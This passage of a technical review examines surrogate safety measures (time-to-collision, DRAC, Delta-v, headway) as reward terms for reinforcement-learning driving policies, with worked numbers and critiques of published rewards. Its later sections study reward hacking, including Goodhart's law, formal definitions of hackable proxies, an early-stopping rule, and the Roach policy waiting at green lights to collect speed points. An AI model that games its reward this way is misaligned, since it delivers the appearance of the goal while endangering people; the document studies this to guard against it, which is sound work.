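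Two measures in the same review avoid this by using a place instead of a person. Time to zebra is the time until a vehicle reaches a pedestrian crossing, whether or not anyone is on it. The proportion of stopping distance divides the distance to a conflict area by the shortest distance in which the vehicle could stop. If a designer treated the end of the van as a conflict area, 12 m ahead, the ratio would be 0.87 at 50 km/h, so the car could not stop in time, and 2.4 at 30 km/h. But the ratio leaves out reaction time, and someone has to mark the places where people might appear, which would mean marking the whole street if it is lined with parked cars.

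### Traffic behind the vehicle

Rewards often apply TTC only to the vehicle in front. Suppose a policy at 25 m/s moves into an empty stretch of the fast lane, 10 m ahead of a car doing 33 m/s. Its own TTC is infinite, but the driver behind has a TTC of 1.25 seconds and has to brake at 3.2 m/s². Braking because of a false detection can cause the same problem. If the policy brakes at 6 m/s² with a car 15 m behind at the same speed, the result can be the same collision as for the motorway pair, but with the policy as the leader. The braking also increases the policy's distance to any traffic ahead, so it may even improve the score on a forward-looking measure.

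*Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* examines a vehicle that changes lanes into the space between two others. It calculates each measure twice, once for the vehicle and the one ahead, and once for the vehicle and the one behind. The second calculation captures the danger to the driver behind but doesn't show who caused it. A reward that used both values would also penalise a policy when another driver came up too close behind, even if the policy had kept a steady speed. The policy could reduce that penalty by speeding up, which is not always safe. The designer could limit this problem by applying the rear penalty only after the policy has changed lanes or braked, but would then have to decide how long the policy's responsibility lasts.

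### Sideways contact and long vehicles

Conventional TTC treats a road as a line, so it does not cover a vehicle that drifts sideways into another. Whether such a drift causes a collision can depend on the other vehicle's length. Suppose a 4.8 m car overtakes another vehicle at a relative speed of 3 m/s, with 1 m of space between their sides. As its front draws level with the other vehicle's rear, the car starts to drift towards it at 0.25 m/s, which would close the space in 4 seconds. If the other vehicle is also a 4.8 m car, the overtaking car is past it after 3.2 seconds and they do not touch. A 16.5 m lorry takes 7.1 seconds to pass, so the car hits it.

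Two-dimensional TTC calculates one time to lengthwise contact and another to sideways contact. The lengthwise time counts only if the vehicles will overlap sideways at that moment, and the sideways time only if they will overlap lengthwise. The measure is the smaller of the times that count. The existing version assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction, which fits poorly when a lorry's tractor and trailer are at an angle. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds each vehicle's heading and calculates the trailer's path behind the tractor.

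One study tested two new versions of time-to-collision (TTC), one assuming constant speed and the other constant acceleration, in 30 simulated cut-ins by a lorry, 15 ending in a sideswipe and 15 in a rear-end collision. In one sideswipe, conventional TTC initially predicted a collision but became infinite about 1.6 seconds before the trailer hit the car. A lorry policy trained with conventional TTC could therefore learn to cut in as soon as its tractor has cleared the car, without waiting for the trailer to clear it too. The existing two-dimensional version of TTC predicted a collision in every case but classified only 7 of the 15 sideswipes correctly, while the new versions classified 14 correctly. At 1.38 seconds before contact, the average error in the predicted time for sideswipes was 32 per cent for the existing two-dimensional version and 10 and 12 per cent for the new ones. For rear-end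 collisions, all three were within about 6 per cent.

Every cut-in in these tests ended in a collision, so the results do not show how often the measures would penalise a safe lane change. The new versions also assume that the tractor keeps its heading, which is wrong whenever it is turning. Li and colleagues' merging example shows how large this kind of error can be. For a car steering towards another lane, a sideways TTC based on its current speed was 20.18 seconds, while a forecast that continued the turn gave 4.66 seconds.

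The problem with the motorway pair also occurs sideways in two-dimensional TTC. If two vehicles drive exactly parallel, 30 cm apart, the sideways closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, so a policy can pass this close to a cyclist without a penalty. A measure based on spacing in all directions would respond to the small gap. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses such a spacing in its learned measure, but compares it with human driving, which does not establish whether the same spacing is safe for a machine.

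### Equal times, unequal crashes

TTC measures how soon a collision would happen but not how severe it would be. A car in town that closes at 5 m/s on another 10 m ahead has a TTC of 2 seconds. So does a car on a motorway that closes at 25 m/s on the end of a queue 50 m ahead. A reward based on TTC is the same for both, so it does not discourage a policy from keeping the same short TTC at much higher speeds. DRAC distinguishes the two cases to some extent, at 1.25 and 6.25 m/s², but it measures how hard the crash is to avoid, not how severe the injuries would be.

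The usual repair is Delta-v, the change in speed that a vehicle undergoes in the crash. If the vehicles move on together after the impact, conservation of momentum gives

Delta-v of vehicle A = closing speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

For cars of equal mass that do not brake, Delta-v is 2.5 m/s in town and 12.5 m/s on the motorway. Westhofen and colleagues' review includes Joksch's rule that the chance of death rises with the fourth power of Delta-v. By that rule, the motorway crash is 625 times as likely to be fatal. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses more detailed curves from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which convert Delta-v into the probability of injuries of different severity, with separate curves for frontal and rear-end crashes.

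The designer still has to choose whose Delta-v counts. If a 30-tonne lorry hits a 1.5-tonne car at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the lorry's by only 0.5 m/s. Penalising only the lorry's own Delta-v therefore trains its policy only weakly to avoid small cars. Injury curves for vehicle occupants do not cover pedestrians.

Delta-v also depends on a forecast of the crash. If the forecast assumes constant speeds, the motorway pair never collides, so there is no Delta-v to penalise. If it assumes delayed braking, the pair collides at 6 m/s and each car's speed changes by 3 m/s, given equal masses. Li and colleagues derive Delta-v under both assumptions. Adding severity to a measure does not fix a blind spot in its forecast. It also introduces a trade-off between frequent mild crashes and rare severe ones. Under the fourth-power rule, avoiding one crash with a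 Delta-v of 12.5 m/s counts as much as avoiding 625 with a Delta-v of 2.5 m/s.

### Crashes with no other road user

A car that takes a bend too fast and hits a tree may crash without any other road user being involved. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car at 25 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 6.25 m/s². A wet road may allow only about 5 m/s², in which case the car slides off. At 20 m/s it needs 4 m/s² and stays on the road. On an empty road, every measure that requires a second road user registers no conflict at either speed, so a policy rewarded for progress receives no safety penalty for the higher speed until it crashes.

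Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, consider this a serious shortcoming of the common measures. They add that drivers constantly pass close to barriers and oncoming traffic on paths that do not cross, but a small deviation would cause a crash. TTC is infinite for two cars that pass each other in opposite lanes at 25 m/s, however narrow the road.

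Li and colleagues' fix is to use the car's current speed and steering to calculate how long it will take to reach the road edge. In their example, a car enters a bend with slightly too little steering, and the measure gives the time until it leaves the road. But the measure also falls during normal driving. In a simulated lane change around an obstacle, it fell from 7.4 to 4.4 seconds because the calculation did not include the driver straightening the wheel. The calculation also assumes that the car goes where its front wheels point, so in the wet bend it would detect too little steering but not a loss of grip.

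Astarita and Giofré suggest simulating the mistakes instead. In their simulation, a driver stops reacting for a set time and continues at the same speed. The program projects the car's path over that time, checks whether it hits a barrier, an obstacle or another vehicle, and adds up the energy of all the resulting crashes. This covers running a red light and drifting into oncoming traffic as well as leaving the road. They report good agreement with crash statistics in preliminary case studies. However, the result depends on how often drivers fail and for how long, which can't be determined from the vehicles' positions.

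### The human driver in the measure

All of these measures share a problem that the repairs don't fix. Researchers checked them on traffic driven by people, so the relation they found between conflicts and crashes includes how quickly people react and how they fail. Some of the numbers explicitly depend on human reaction times. Behera and colleagues evaluate their predictions at 1.38 seconds before contact because an earlier study found that to be drivers' median response time in daylight. At night it was 1.63 seconds.

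Jiao and colleagues explain that people feel more at risk as another road user approaches, and keep a distance they find acceptable. An unusually small gap between two human drivers may therefore indicate a mistake, but a learned policy may leave the same gap because its reward permits it.

Laughter's simulations show how much the driver matters when the starting situation is the same. The formula predicted contact in 16.5 per cent of the trials, but 30.2 per cent ended in contact, because the simulated followers braked more gently than the 6 m/s² in the formula. A designer can measure reaction time and braking strength and replace the values in the formula. Failures are harder to deal with, because they may follow an entirely different pattern.

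In this example, two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, so they collide if the follower's delay in braking is longer than its headway. The numbers in the table are invented. The human driver usually responds within a second or so, but occasionally much later. The machine responds within 0.2 seconds, except in one of every 1,000 emergencies, when it does not detect that the leader is braking and never responds.

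| Headway | Human driver crashes in | Machine crashes in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 990 of 1,000 emergencies | 1 of 1,000 |
| 1 s | 500 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 3 s | 0.5 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |

A study of human drivers would correctly find that longer headways prevent crashes. This machine's crash risk is the same at any headway above 0.2 seconds, because a driver that never brakes closes any gap. Compared with the human driver, it is far safer at a headway of half a second but twice as dangerous at three seconds. Training it to keep longer headways would improve its conflict record but wouldn't prevent any of these crashes.

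## Writing the measure into a reward

A designer has to convert the values of a conflict measure, which are in units such as seconds or metres per second squared, into reward points. Because the reward is a single number, the designer also has to weight these points against those for progress, comfort and avoiding a crash. Different choices can train very different driving, even with the same measure.

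### Which measures suit a reward

*Towards Safe and Sustainable Autonomous Vehicles Using Environmentally-Friendly Criticality Metrics* (2022, corrected 2023), from the German Aerospace Center, reviews nearly fifty measures for use in rewards. Under its criterion, a measure is suitable only if the driving the designer wants also gets the measure's best value. Several measures that work well on recordings fail this test.

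Encroachment time is how long a road user spends inside a conflict area, such as the middle of a junction. Rewarding short encroachment times rewards speed, because a car crosses a 10 m area in 1 second at 10 m/s but in half a second at 20 m/s. A reward that rises with PET instead trains the car that arrives second to drive slowly. Suppose that car is 30 m from a shared patch of road that another car will leave in 1 second. At 15 m/s it arrives after 2 seconds and the PET is 1 second, while at 5 m/s it arrives after 6 seconds and the PET is 5 seconds. Both measures would also need a version that can be calculated during the drive.

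TTC has a value at every instant, but it can't be used to rank manoeuvres that all make it infinite, so following at a sensible distance, dropping far behind and parking score the same. The German Aerospace Center team warns that training may then fail to converge. The team sees a use for TTC alone only in emergencies, where every available manoeuvre leaves the TTC finite and the policy has to learn to brake.

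The team also rejects time to zebra and the proportion of stopping distance, the two measures that could account for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Both get worse as a car nears a crossing, which it eventually has to drive over.

Some formulas even give the wrong sign. Deceleration to safety time is the braking a follower needs to match the leader's speed while staying a set time t behind it:

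(v_F − v_L)² / (2 × (g − v_L · t))

If a follower is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 15 m/s, and t is 2 seconds, the result is −1.25 m/s², which amounts to speeding up, even though the follower is already too close and still closing. A reward that penalises high values would rate this situation above a safe approach from further back.

DRAC, which leaves out the safety time, does not have this problem, and the team considers it usable. The team rates headway and plain distance among the most suitable measures, with a penalty for departing from a target. It proposes a target of 2 seconds for headway.

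### Penalties below a threshold

The simplest conflict term deducts a fixed amount whenever the measure passes a threshold. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) deducts 0.1 points for every 0.1-second step in which the TTC to the vehicle ahead is below a threshold. At the start of each training episode, every simulated car is given its own random threshold between 0 and 10 seconds as an input, alongside its observations of the traffic. A single network thus learns many driving styles, and fixing the threshold and several other settings after training selects one of them. The threshold is 1 second for an aggressive driver, 3 for a normal one and 8 for a cautious one.

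This lets a designer compare thresholds without training a new policy for each. However, a fixed penalty also applies to a lot of ordinary braking. Suppose a car at 9 m/s brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a stationary queue. Its TTC is under 3 seconds for about five seconds, so the normal driver loses 5 points. A driver who hits the queue at 9 m/s loses 3.9 points for the crash and 3 for the low TTC before it. The crash is still worse, and it also loses the point for reaching the destination, but the margin is small. A policy can avoid the deduction by slowing earlier, so that its speed in m/s never exceeds a third of the gap in metres.

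A fixed penalty is also the same for a TTC of 2.9 seconds as for one of 0.3 seconds. Other designers make the penalty grow as TTC falls. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses (TTC / 4)² − 1 below 4 seconds. The German Aerospace Center team tried −1 / TTC, and a widely used reward from 2019 is log(TTC / 7) below 7 seconds. The table gives the points per step before any weighting, calculated with natural logarithms.

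| TTC | Fixed, below 3 s | Squared, below 4 s | Inverse | Logarithmic, below 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| 3 s | 0 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.85 |
| 2 s | −0.10 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 1 s | −0.10 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.95 |
| 0.5 s | −0.10 | −0.98 | −2.00 | −2.64 |
| 0.1 s | −0.10 | −1.00 | −10.00 | −4.25 |

The other terms of these rewards differ, so only the shapes are comparable. The squared penalty is nearly flat where TTC is lowest, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a heavy penalty for near-crashes. A drop in TTC from 4 seconds to 2 adds 0.75 points, but a drop from 1 second to 0.1 adds only 0.06, so this penalty mainly trains a policy to avoid mild conflicts. The inverse and logarithmic forms mainly train a policy to avoid severe conflicts, because they are steepest just before contact.

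### A much-copied reward for car-following

The logarithmic penalty comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*. They extracted 1,341 car-following events from 45 minutes of rush-hour traffic recorded on Interstate 80 near San Francisco. In their simulation, each leader drives exactly as it did in the recording, and the policy sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. The reward at each step is

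reward = log(TTC / 7) + headway term − jerk² / 3,600

The first term is zero if the TTC is above 7 seconds or the cars are not closing. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and stands for discomfort. (Anyone who copies the formula should check a sign. The published equations use one symbol for relative speed throughout and define it as the leader's speed minus the follower's, which would make the TTC positive when the gap is opening.)

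Earlier work used TTC limits between 1.5 and 5 seconds, but Zhu and colleagues set theirs at 7 seconds, which marked off the lowest 10 per cent of values in their recordings. The threshold therefore reflects how people drove in heavy traffic on one afternoon, and it has no established connection with crashes.

The headway term also comes from the recordings. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to the drivers' headways and used its density as the reward for a headway h:

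headway term = exp(−(ln h − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (h σ √(2π)), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365

The more common a headway was on Interstate 80, the more points it earns.

| Headway | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per step | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

A policy can gain 0.28 points a step, or 2.8 a second, by shortening its headway from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds. The TTC term does not prevent this. At 15 m/s the gap shrinks from 30 m to 19.5 m, and if the car closes at 1 m/s, its TTC never drops below 19.5 seconds. Zhu and colleagues deliberately rewarded the shorter headway because it lets a road carry more traffic. But they also note that several American driver training programmes consider it hard to follow safely at less than 2 seconds, and that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. Their headway term gives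 the same reward for 0.8 seconds as for 2.

The term does help with the tailgating that TTC misses. The motorway pair in the previous section would earn only 0.07 points a step.

Zhu and colleagues trained the policy on 938 of the events and tested it on the rest. The minimum TTC was under 5 seconds in nearly 35 per cent of the recorded events and in about 8 per cent of the policy's. Its headways stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while those of the recorded drivers ranged from 0 to 6. This is a clear change in behaviour but weak evidence of safety. The reward penalised a low TTC, so the test mostly confirms that training worked. Zhu and colleagues do not report a crash rate. They also picked the version of the policy that earned the most reward on the test events, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

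After training, the policy earned about 0.64 points a step, close to the maximum of the headway term. It had learned to keep the most common headway, 1.3 seconds, and to avoid penalties. Whether that headway is safe depends on how hard the leader might brake. At 20 m/s, the headway is a gap of 26 m. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 33 m, which leaves the follower 59 m. The follower can brake at no more than 3 m/s² and needs 67 m, so it hits the leader even if it responds at once. Zhu and colleagues took the 3 m/s² limit from the recorded followers, so their data probably contained no such emergency.

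### Distance from a target

Kumar and colleagues adapted the headway term for traffic lights. Headway becomes very large as a car slows to a stop, even if the gap is normal, so they instead set a target gap of 2 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The reward is highest at the target and falls on both sides along a lognormal curve. They chose this curve because it falls more steeply on the short side. It does fall more steeply per metre, but with their settings, half the target gap and double the target gap both earn 79 per cent of the maximum. At 10 m/s the target is 17 m, so a car only 8.5 m behind its leader loses about a fifth of the gap reward.

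Two trained policies were tested behind 63 lead vehicles that drones had filmed in Athens. They kept shorter gaps than the human drivers, at a similar TTC, and never collided. But a separate rule also helps prevent collisions, by overriding the policy and braking at 4 m/s² whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance. When both vehicles have the same speed, that distance is only 2 m shorter than the target gap, so the rule stops the policy from tailgating whatever the reward is. The test can't separate the rule's effect from the reward's.

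### A factor that scales progress

In a sum, a policy can make up for a conflict penalty by earning more points for speed. A product limits this. The German Aerospace Center team proposes

reward = (v / v_max) × (1 − required deceleration / available deceleration)

Suppose the maximum speed is 30 m/s and the available braking is 8 m/s². A car at 20 m/s, 20 m behind another at 10 m/s, needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². It earns 0.67 × 0.69 = 0.46 points. If the required braking exceeds what is available, the reward becomes negative, and extra speed makes it more negative. A parked car earns nothing, so the policy can't score well by staying parked. CaRL, a driving policy trained with a deliberately simple reward, and the PDM Score, which rates driving in the NAVSIM benchmark, also multiply by penalty factors.

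A reward calculated as a product has the same blind spots as the conflict measure it includes. For example, a car that matches its leader's speed of 20 m/s earns the full 0.67 points whether it is 50 m or 5 m behind.

Rewards are also hard to estimate from recordings, because the other vehicles reacted to what the recorded driver did. If the policy would have taken a different path, nobody knows how they would have responded, and the algorithm may predict too high a reward for it. *Beyond Policy Support* trains a policy on fixed recordings of traffic, without a simulator, using a reward that scales progress by factors that include TTC. To counter the problem, it penalises paths that fit poorly with the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles. On a set of hard test scenarios with reactive traffic, this raised the average driving score from 70.1 to 72.9 out of 100.

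### Six rewards on one road

The German Aerospace Center team trained six policies to follow the same leader, each with a different conflict term in its reward. The leader accelerates along a straight road and stops twice, after about 200 m and 600 m. Every reward included a 3,000-point crash penalty, and the last four also included the car's speed. Each policy trained for 10 million steps.

| Conflict term | What the policy did |
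|---|---|
| Distance, with a target of 50 m | Followed most closely, and came within about 5 m |
| Headway, with a target of 2 s | Never came closer than 20 m, and held 2 s only briefly |
| Inverse of TTC | Followed, and came within about 10 m |
| Fixed penalty if TTC, including the car's own acceleration, is under 2 s | Kept a cautious distance |
| Inverse of TTC, assuming that the leader brakes as hard as it can | Barely moved |
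| Speed × (1 − required / available deceleration) | Followed, and came within about 5 m |

None of the five policies that followed the leader crashed. The closest approaches probably came while the leader was stopping, when a gap of 5 m is normal. The policy with the fixed penalty and the one that barely moved both did better on required deceleration than the policy trained on that measure.

The team thinks the policy barely moved because its reward gives distance from the leader more weight than speed. This is doubtful. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², a car following 50 m behind at full speed loses 0.28 points a step for the conflict term and gains 1 for speed, while a parked car gains nothing. The reward therefore favours following, and the policy more likely failed to learn. Its throttle was still random after training, which the team takes as a sign that it had learned little. The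 crash penalty may have contributed, since a car that stays put never incurs it. A designer can often distinguish a bad reward from failed training by calculating what the alternative behaviour would have earned, but not by watching the car.

### Trials that counted collisions

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, compared policies trained with and without a risk term and counted actual collisions in the CARLA simulator. The policies had to cross junctions that had no traffic lights, among other vehicles and obstacles. They were trained at seven junctions and tested at three others.

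One part of the risk term penalises coming closer to a vehicle or obstacle than a fixed clearance. For vehicles on crossing paths, another part uses Zhu and colleagues' logarithm with the same threshold of 7 seconds, except that the penalty stops growing below 0.7 seconds. For vehicles travelling in the same or opposite directions, the risk term uses a clearance adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances in the worst case. Behind a leader, the worst case is that the leader brakes at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 4 m/s, a typical speed in this trial, the clearance is 4.7 m. For the motorway pair, travelling 15 m apart at 30 m/s, it would be 79 m, so the risk term penalises tailgating even when the two speeds match.

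The table compares the full reward with one that lacks only the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions without and with the risk term | Left the road without and with it | Either failure without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% and 19.6% | 0.2% and 7.3% | 35.7% and 26.9% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% and 30.5% | 0.1% and 8.9% | 54.0% and 39.4% |
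| 1.0 | 62.7% and 38.8% | 0.0% and 12.8% | 62.7% and 51.6% |

The risk term cut collisions substantially at every density. Abouelazm and colleagues give the average reduction as 21 per cent, but it is 21 percentage points, or about 42 per cent of the collisions. Average speeds hardly changed, so the policy did not achieve this by crawling. But it left the road far more often, perhaps because it steered away from other vehicles to avoid the penalty. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell by only about 11 percentage points. Abouelazm and colleagues call the extra departures a necessary trade-off, although a different balance between the reward terms might have reduced them.

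The trial is good evidence that a penalty for risk can prevent collisions as well as improve a conflict measure. It does not isolate the effect of TTC, which was only one part of the penalty. Even the best policy failed in more than a quarter of its drives, so the result may not carry over to a policy that rarely crashes.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested a TTC term by itself, on a much better policy. They took the normal driver from their adjustable network and switched off its TTC penalty by lowering the threshold from 3 seconds to zero. Over 1,000 busy scenarios, the share with a collision that was the car's fault rose from 3.7 to 4.8 per cent. That is about 11 more collisions, with a standard error of about 9 if the two sets of runs are independent, so chance could explain the increase. The car's average speed rose by 0.74 m/s from 8.95 m/s. Cutting the crash penalty to a tenth raised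 the collision share by a similar amount, 1.2 points. The team also changed only the input to a trained network, and a policy that had never trained with a TTC penalty might behave differently.

The largest effect of a conflict term is still the one Cui and colleagues found for cars that cut in. All three trials used simulated cars, and none measured crash rates on real roads.

### What a crash costs

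Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of error to check for in a driving reward. The rewards above provide examples of most of them.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A hint about how to drive that makes driving less safe | Zhu and colleagues give more points for a headway of 1.3 s than for 2 s |
| A ranking of whole drives that differs from people's | Hitting an obstacle can score better than waiting behind it |
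| Too much crash risk in return for other gains | Kumar and colleagues' crash penalty, worked through below |
| A loophole that training can find | Speed multiplied by a braking factor gives full points for tailgating at matched speed |
| A missing consideration | Zhu and colleagues' reward leaves out the traffic behind |
| The same consideration counted twice | Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by leaving headway out of their comfort term, because the risk term covers it |
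| Tuning by trial and error | Kumar and colleagues settled on their crash penalty after trying different weights |
| An incomplete description of the training problem | It is unclear whether a weight of 50 multiplies Kumar and colleagues' crash penalty of 50 |

The second error can make a policy crash on purpose. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox and colleagues, give the example of a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the reward deducts points for lack of progress, a long enough wait loses more points than a collision. They therefore do not penalise a policy that runs out of time. But their reward still deducts 0.125 points a step from a stationary car for departing from the desired speed, and 25 points for a collision at very low speed. Unless training discounts later rewards, waiting for more than 200 steps loses more points than such a collision.

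A designer can check for the third error by calculating how often a policy could crash and still earn as much as a safer one. Kumar and colleagues' reward gives up to 1.5 points for the gap at each 0.04-second step. Suppose one policy keeps the target gap and sometimes crashes, while another keeps double that gap and never crashes.

1. The closer policy earns 1.5 points a step. The other earns 79 per cent of that, or 1.18.
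2. Training discounts later rewards by 1 per cent a step, so the safer policy's future reward is worth 1.18 / 0.01 = 118 points.
3. A crash costs 50 points and ends the episode, which forfeits about 118 more. With the lost points for that step, the total is about 170.
4. The closer policy gains 0.32 points a step, so the two come out equal if it crashes about once in 525 steps.

That is one crash every 21 seconds. If the weight of 50 does multiply the penalty, each crash deducts 2,500 points and the break-even rate is one crash every five and a half minutes, or about every 3 km at 10 m/s. The override would prevent most such crashes, but the reward alone would not train the policy to avoid them.

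For comparison, Tarko and Lizarazo's estimate for young male drivers comes to one rear-end crash per 148,000 km of car-following. At that rate, the crash penalty would have to be about 120 million points for the two policies to score equally. Few training algorithms would work with a penalty so much larger than every other reward. Designers therefore rely on the conflict term to discourage risky driving, but they did not base its points in any of these rewards on how much each conflict adds to the chance of a crash.

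## Recognising a policy that exploits its reward

Training can raise a policy's reward while its driving gets worse, because the points in these rewards are not tied to crash risk. The driving often improves first, which makes the problem easy to miss. This pattern has a mathematical explanation, and researchers have seen several driving policies exploit their rewards.

### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

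Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) predicts that optimising a proxy during training improves the true objective at first and then, past some point, makes it worse. With a TTC penalty, for example, an untrained policy runs into the cars ahead, and learning to avoid low TTCs prevents many of those crashes. Later gains in reward may come from matching the speed of the car ahead at a very short gap, which makes a crash more likely.

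Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J be the expected return of a policy, calculated once with the proxy and once with the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Suppose policy A keeps a headway of 2 seconds, but its TTC sometimes falls below 3 seconds as it approaches a queue. Policy B follows a quarter of a second behind its leader at the same speed. With a TTC penalty, switching from A to B raises the reward, although A is safer. One such pair of policies is enough to make the proxy hackable.

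Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one, so the reward is hackable. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a cleaning plan never scores higher than one the owner would prefer.

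Such harmless omissions disappear once a policy may act at random. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin before each drive:

1. Suppose the proxy and the true objective never disagree. Then one policy is best by both, and another is worst by both.
2. Before each drive, use the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
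3. Take any other policy, and suppose that its proxy return equals that of the mixture with λ = 0.6, but its true return equals that of the mixture with λ = 0.4.
4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then has a lower proxy return than this policy and a higher true return, so the proxy is hackable after all.

The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the true objective rank all policies identically. The only other exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that cannot make a random choice in advance, and show that it still holds when the comparison includes only policies with a high proxy return.

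No conflict measure ranks all possible policies exactly by crash risk, so every reward based on one is hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not training will find it.

### Why the true objective rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. The return is found by multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Training tends to move the policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest until it reaches a side, and then along that side.

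In an invented example, a car can only tailgate, follow at a safe distance or stand still. The proxy reward is 0 points for tailgating, 1 for following safely and 2 for standing still, while the true values are 0, 3 and 1. An untrained policy spends a third of its time on each.

| Stage of training | Tailgating | Safe following | Standing still | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
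| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| First side reached | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the policy raises the proxy fastest by replacing tailgating with standing still, which also improves the true return. Once no tailgating is left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing safe following with standing still, and the true return falls below its starting value.

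The proxy and the true objective each have a direction in which they rise fastest, and the angle between those directions measures how much the two differ. The angle is zero if both rank all policies identically, and it is 71 degrees in this example. A fall in the true objective becomes more likely as the angle widens. It also becomes more likely as training continues, because each new side turns the path further from the proxy's original direction.

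Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew the true rewards at random and created proxies at various distances from them. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The falls were smaller in policies that gave less weight to later rewards. The percentage isn't a forecast for driving, because driving rewards aren't drawn at random and the count includes even very small falls.

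### Stopping training early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. A designer first decides on an angle θ that the true objective is unlikely to exceed, and then stops training as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (gain per unit of distance in the proxy's steepest direction)

In the example, the proxy rises at its full rate until the first side and at half that rate afterwards. The sine of 30 degrees is one half, so the rule stops training at the peak for any θ above 30 degrees. (The published pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

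The rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it stops as soon as any objective within the angle could get worse. The guarantee does not hold if the real angle is wider than θ.

Both inputs are hard to obtain for a driving policy. The distance between two policies depends on how often each takes every action in every situation. The angle depends on the true risk, which the conflict measure replaced because it was hard to observe. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a resource-intensive evaluation, such as expert judgement. A cruder approach is to save the policy at intervals during training and evaluate each version on quantities that are not in the reward.

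### Waiting at green lights

Roach is a widely used driving policy for the CARLA simulator. Its reward adds up points for being close to a desired speed, position and direction, all set by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through a green soon earns full speed points again once the light turns red, with no risk of a collision. If the lights were red for three quarters of the time, a car that never moved would earn at least 75 per cent of the available speed points for as long as the episode lasted.

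Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with images from individual drives. After about 2 million simulated steps, one policy stood still at a green light. In many training runs the policy later stopped waiting but still approached green lights more slowly than usual. In one drive, a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues think that slowing down raised its chance of reaching the next red phase. On a chart of speeds, this could look like caution at junctions. The policy exploited the speed term, and no conflict measure was involved.

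CaRL's reward is simpler. At each step, the policy earns the percentage of the route it has completed in that step, multiplied by penalty factors for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the episode. A route is worth 100 points in total, so waiting earns nothing. CaRL compares the two rewards at two batch sizes, the number of simulated steps used for each policy update. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Scores are means over five training runs, with standard deviations.

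| Reward | Batch of 256 steps | Batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

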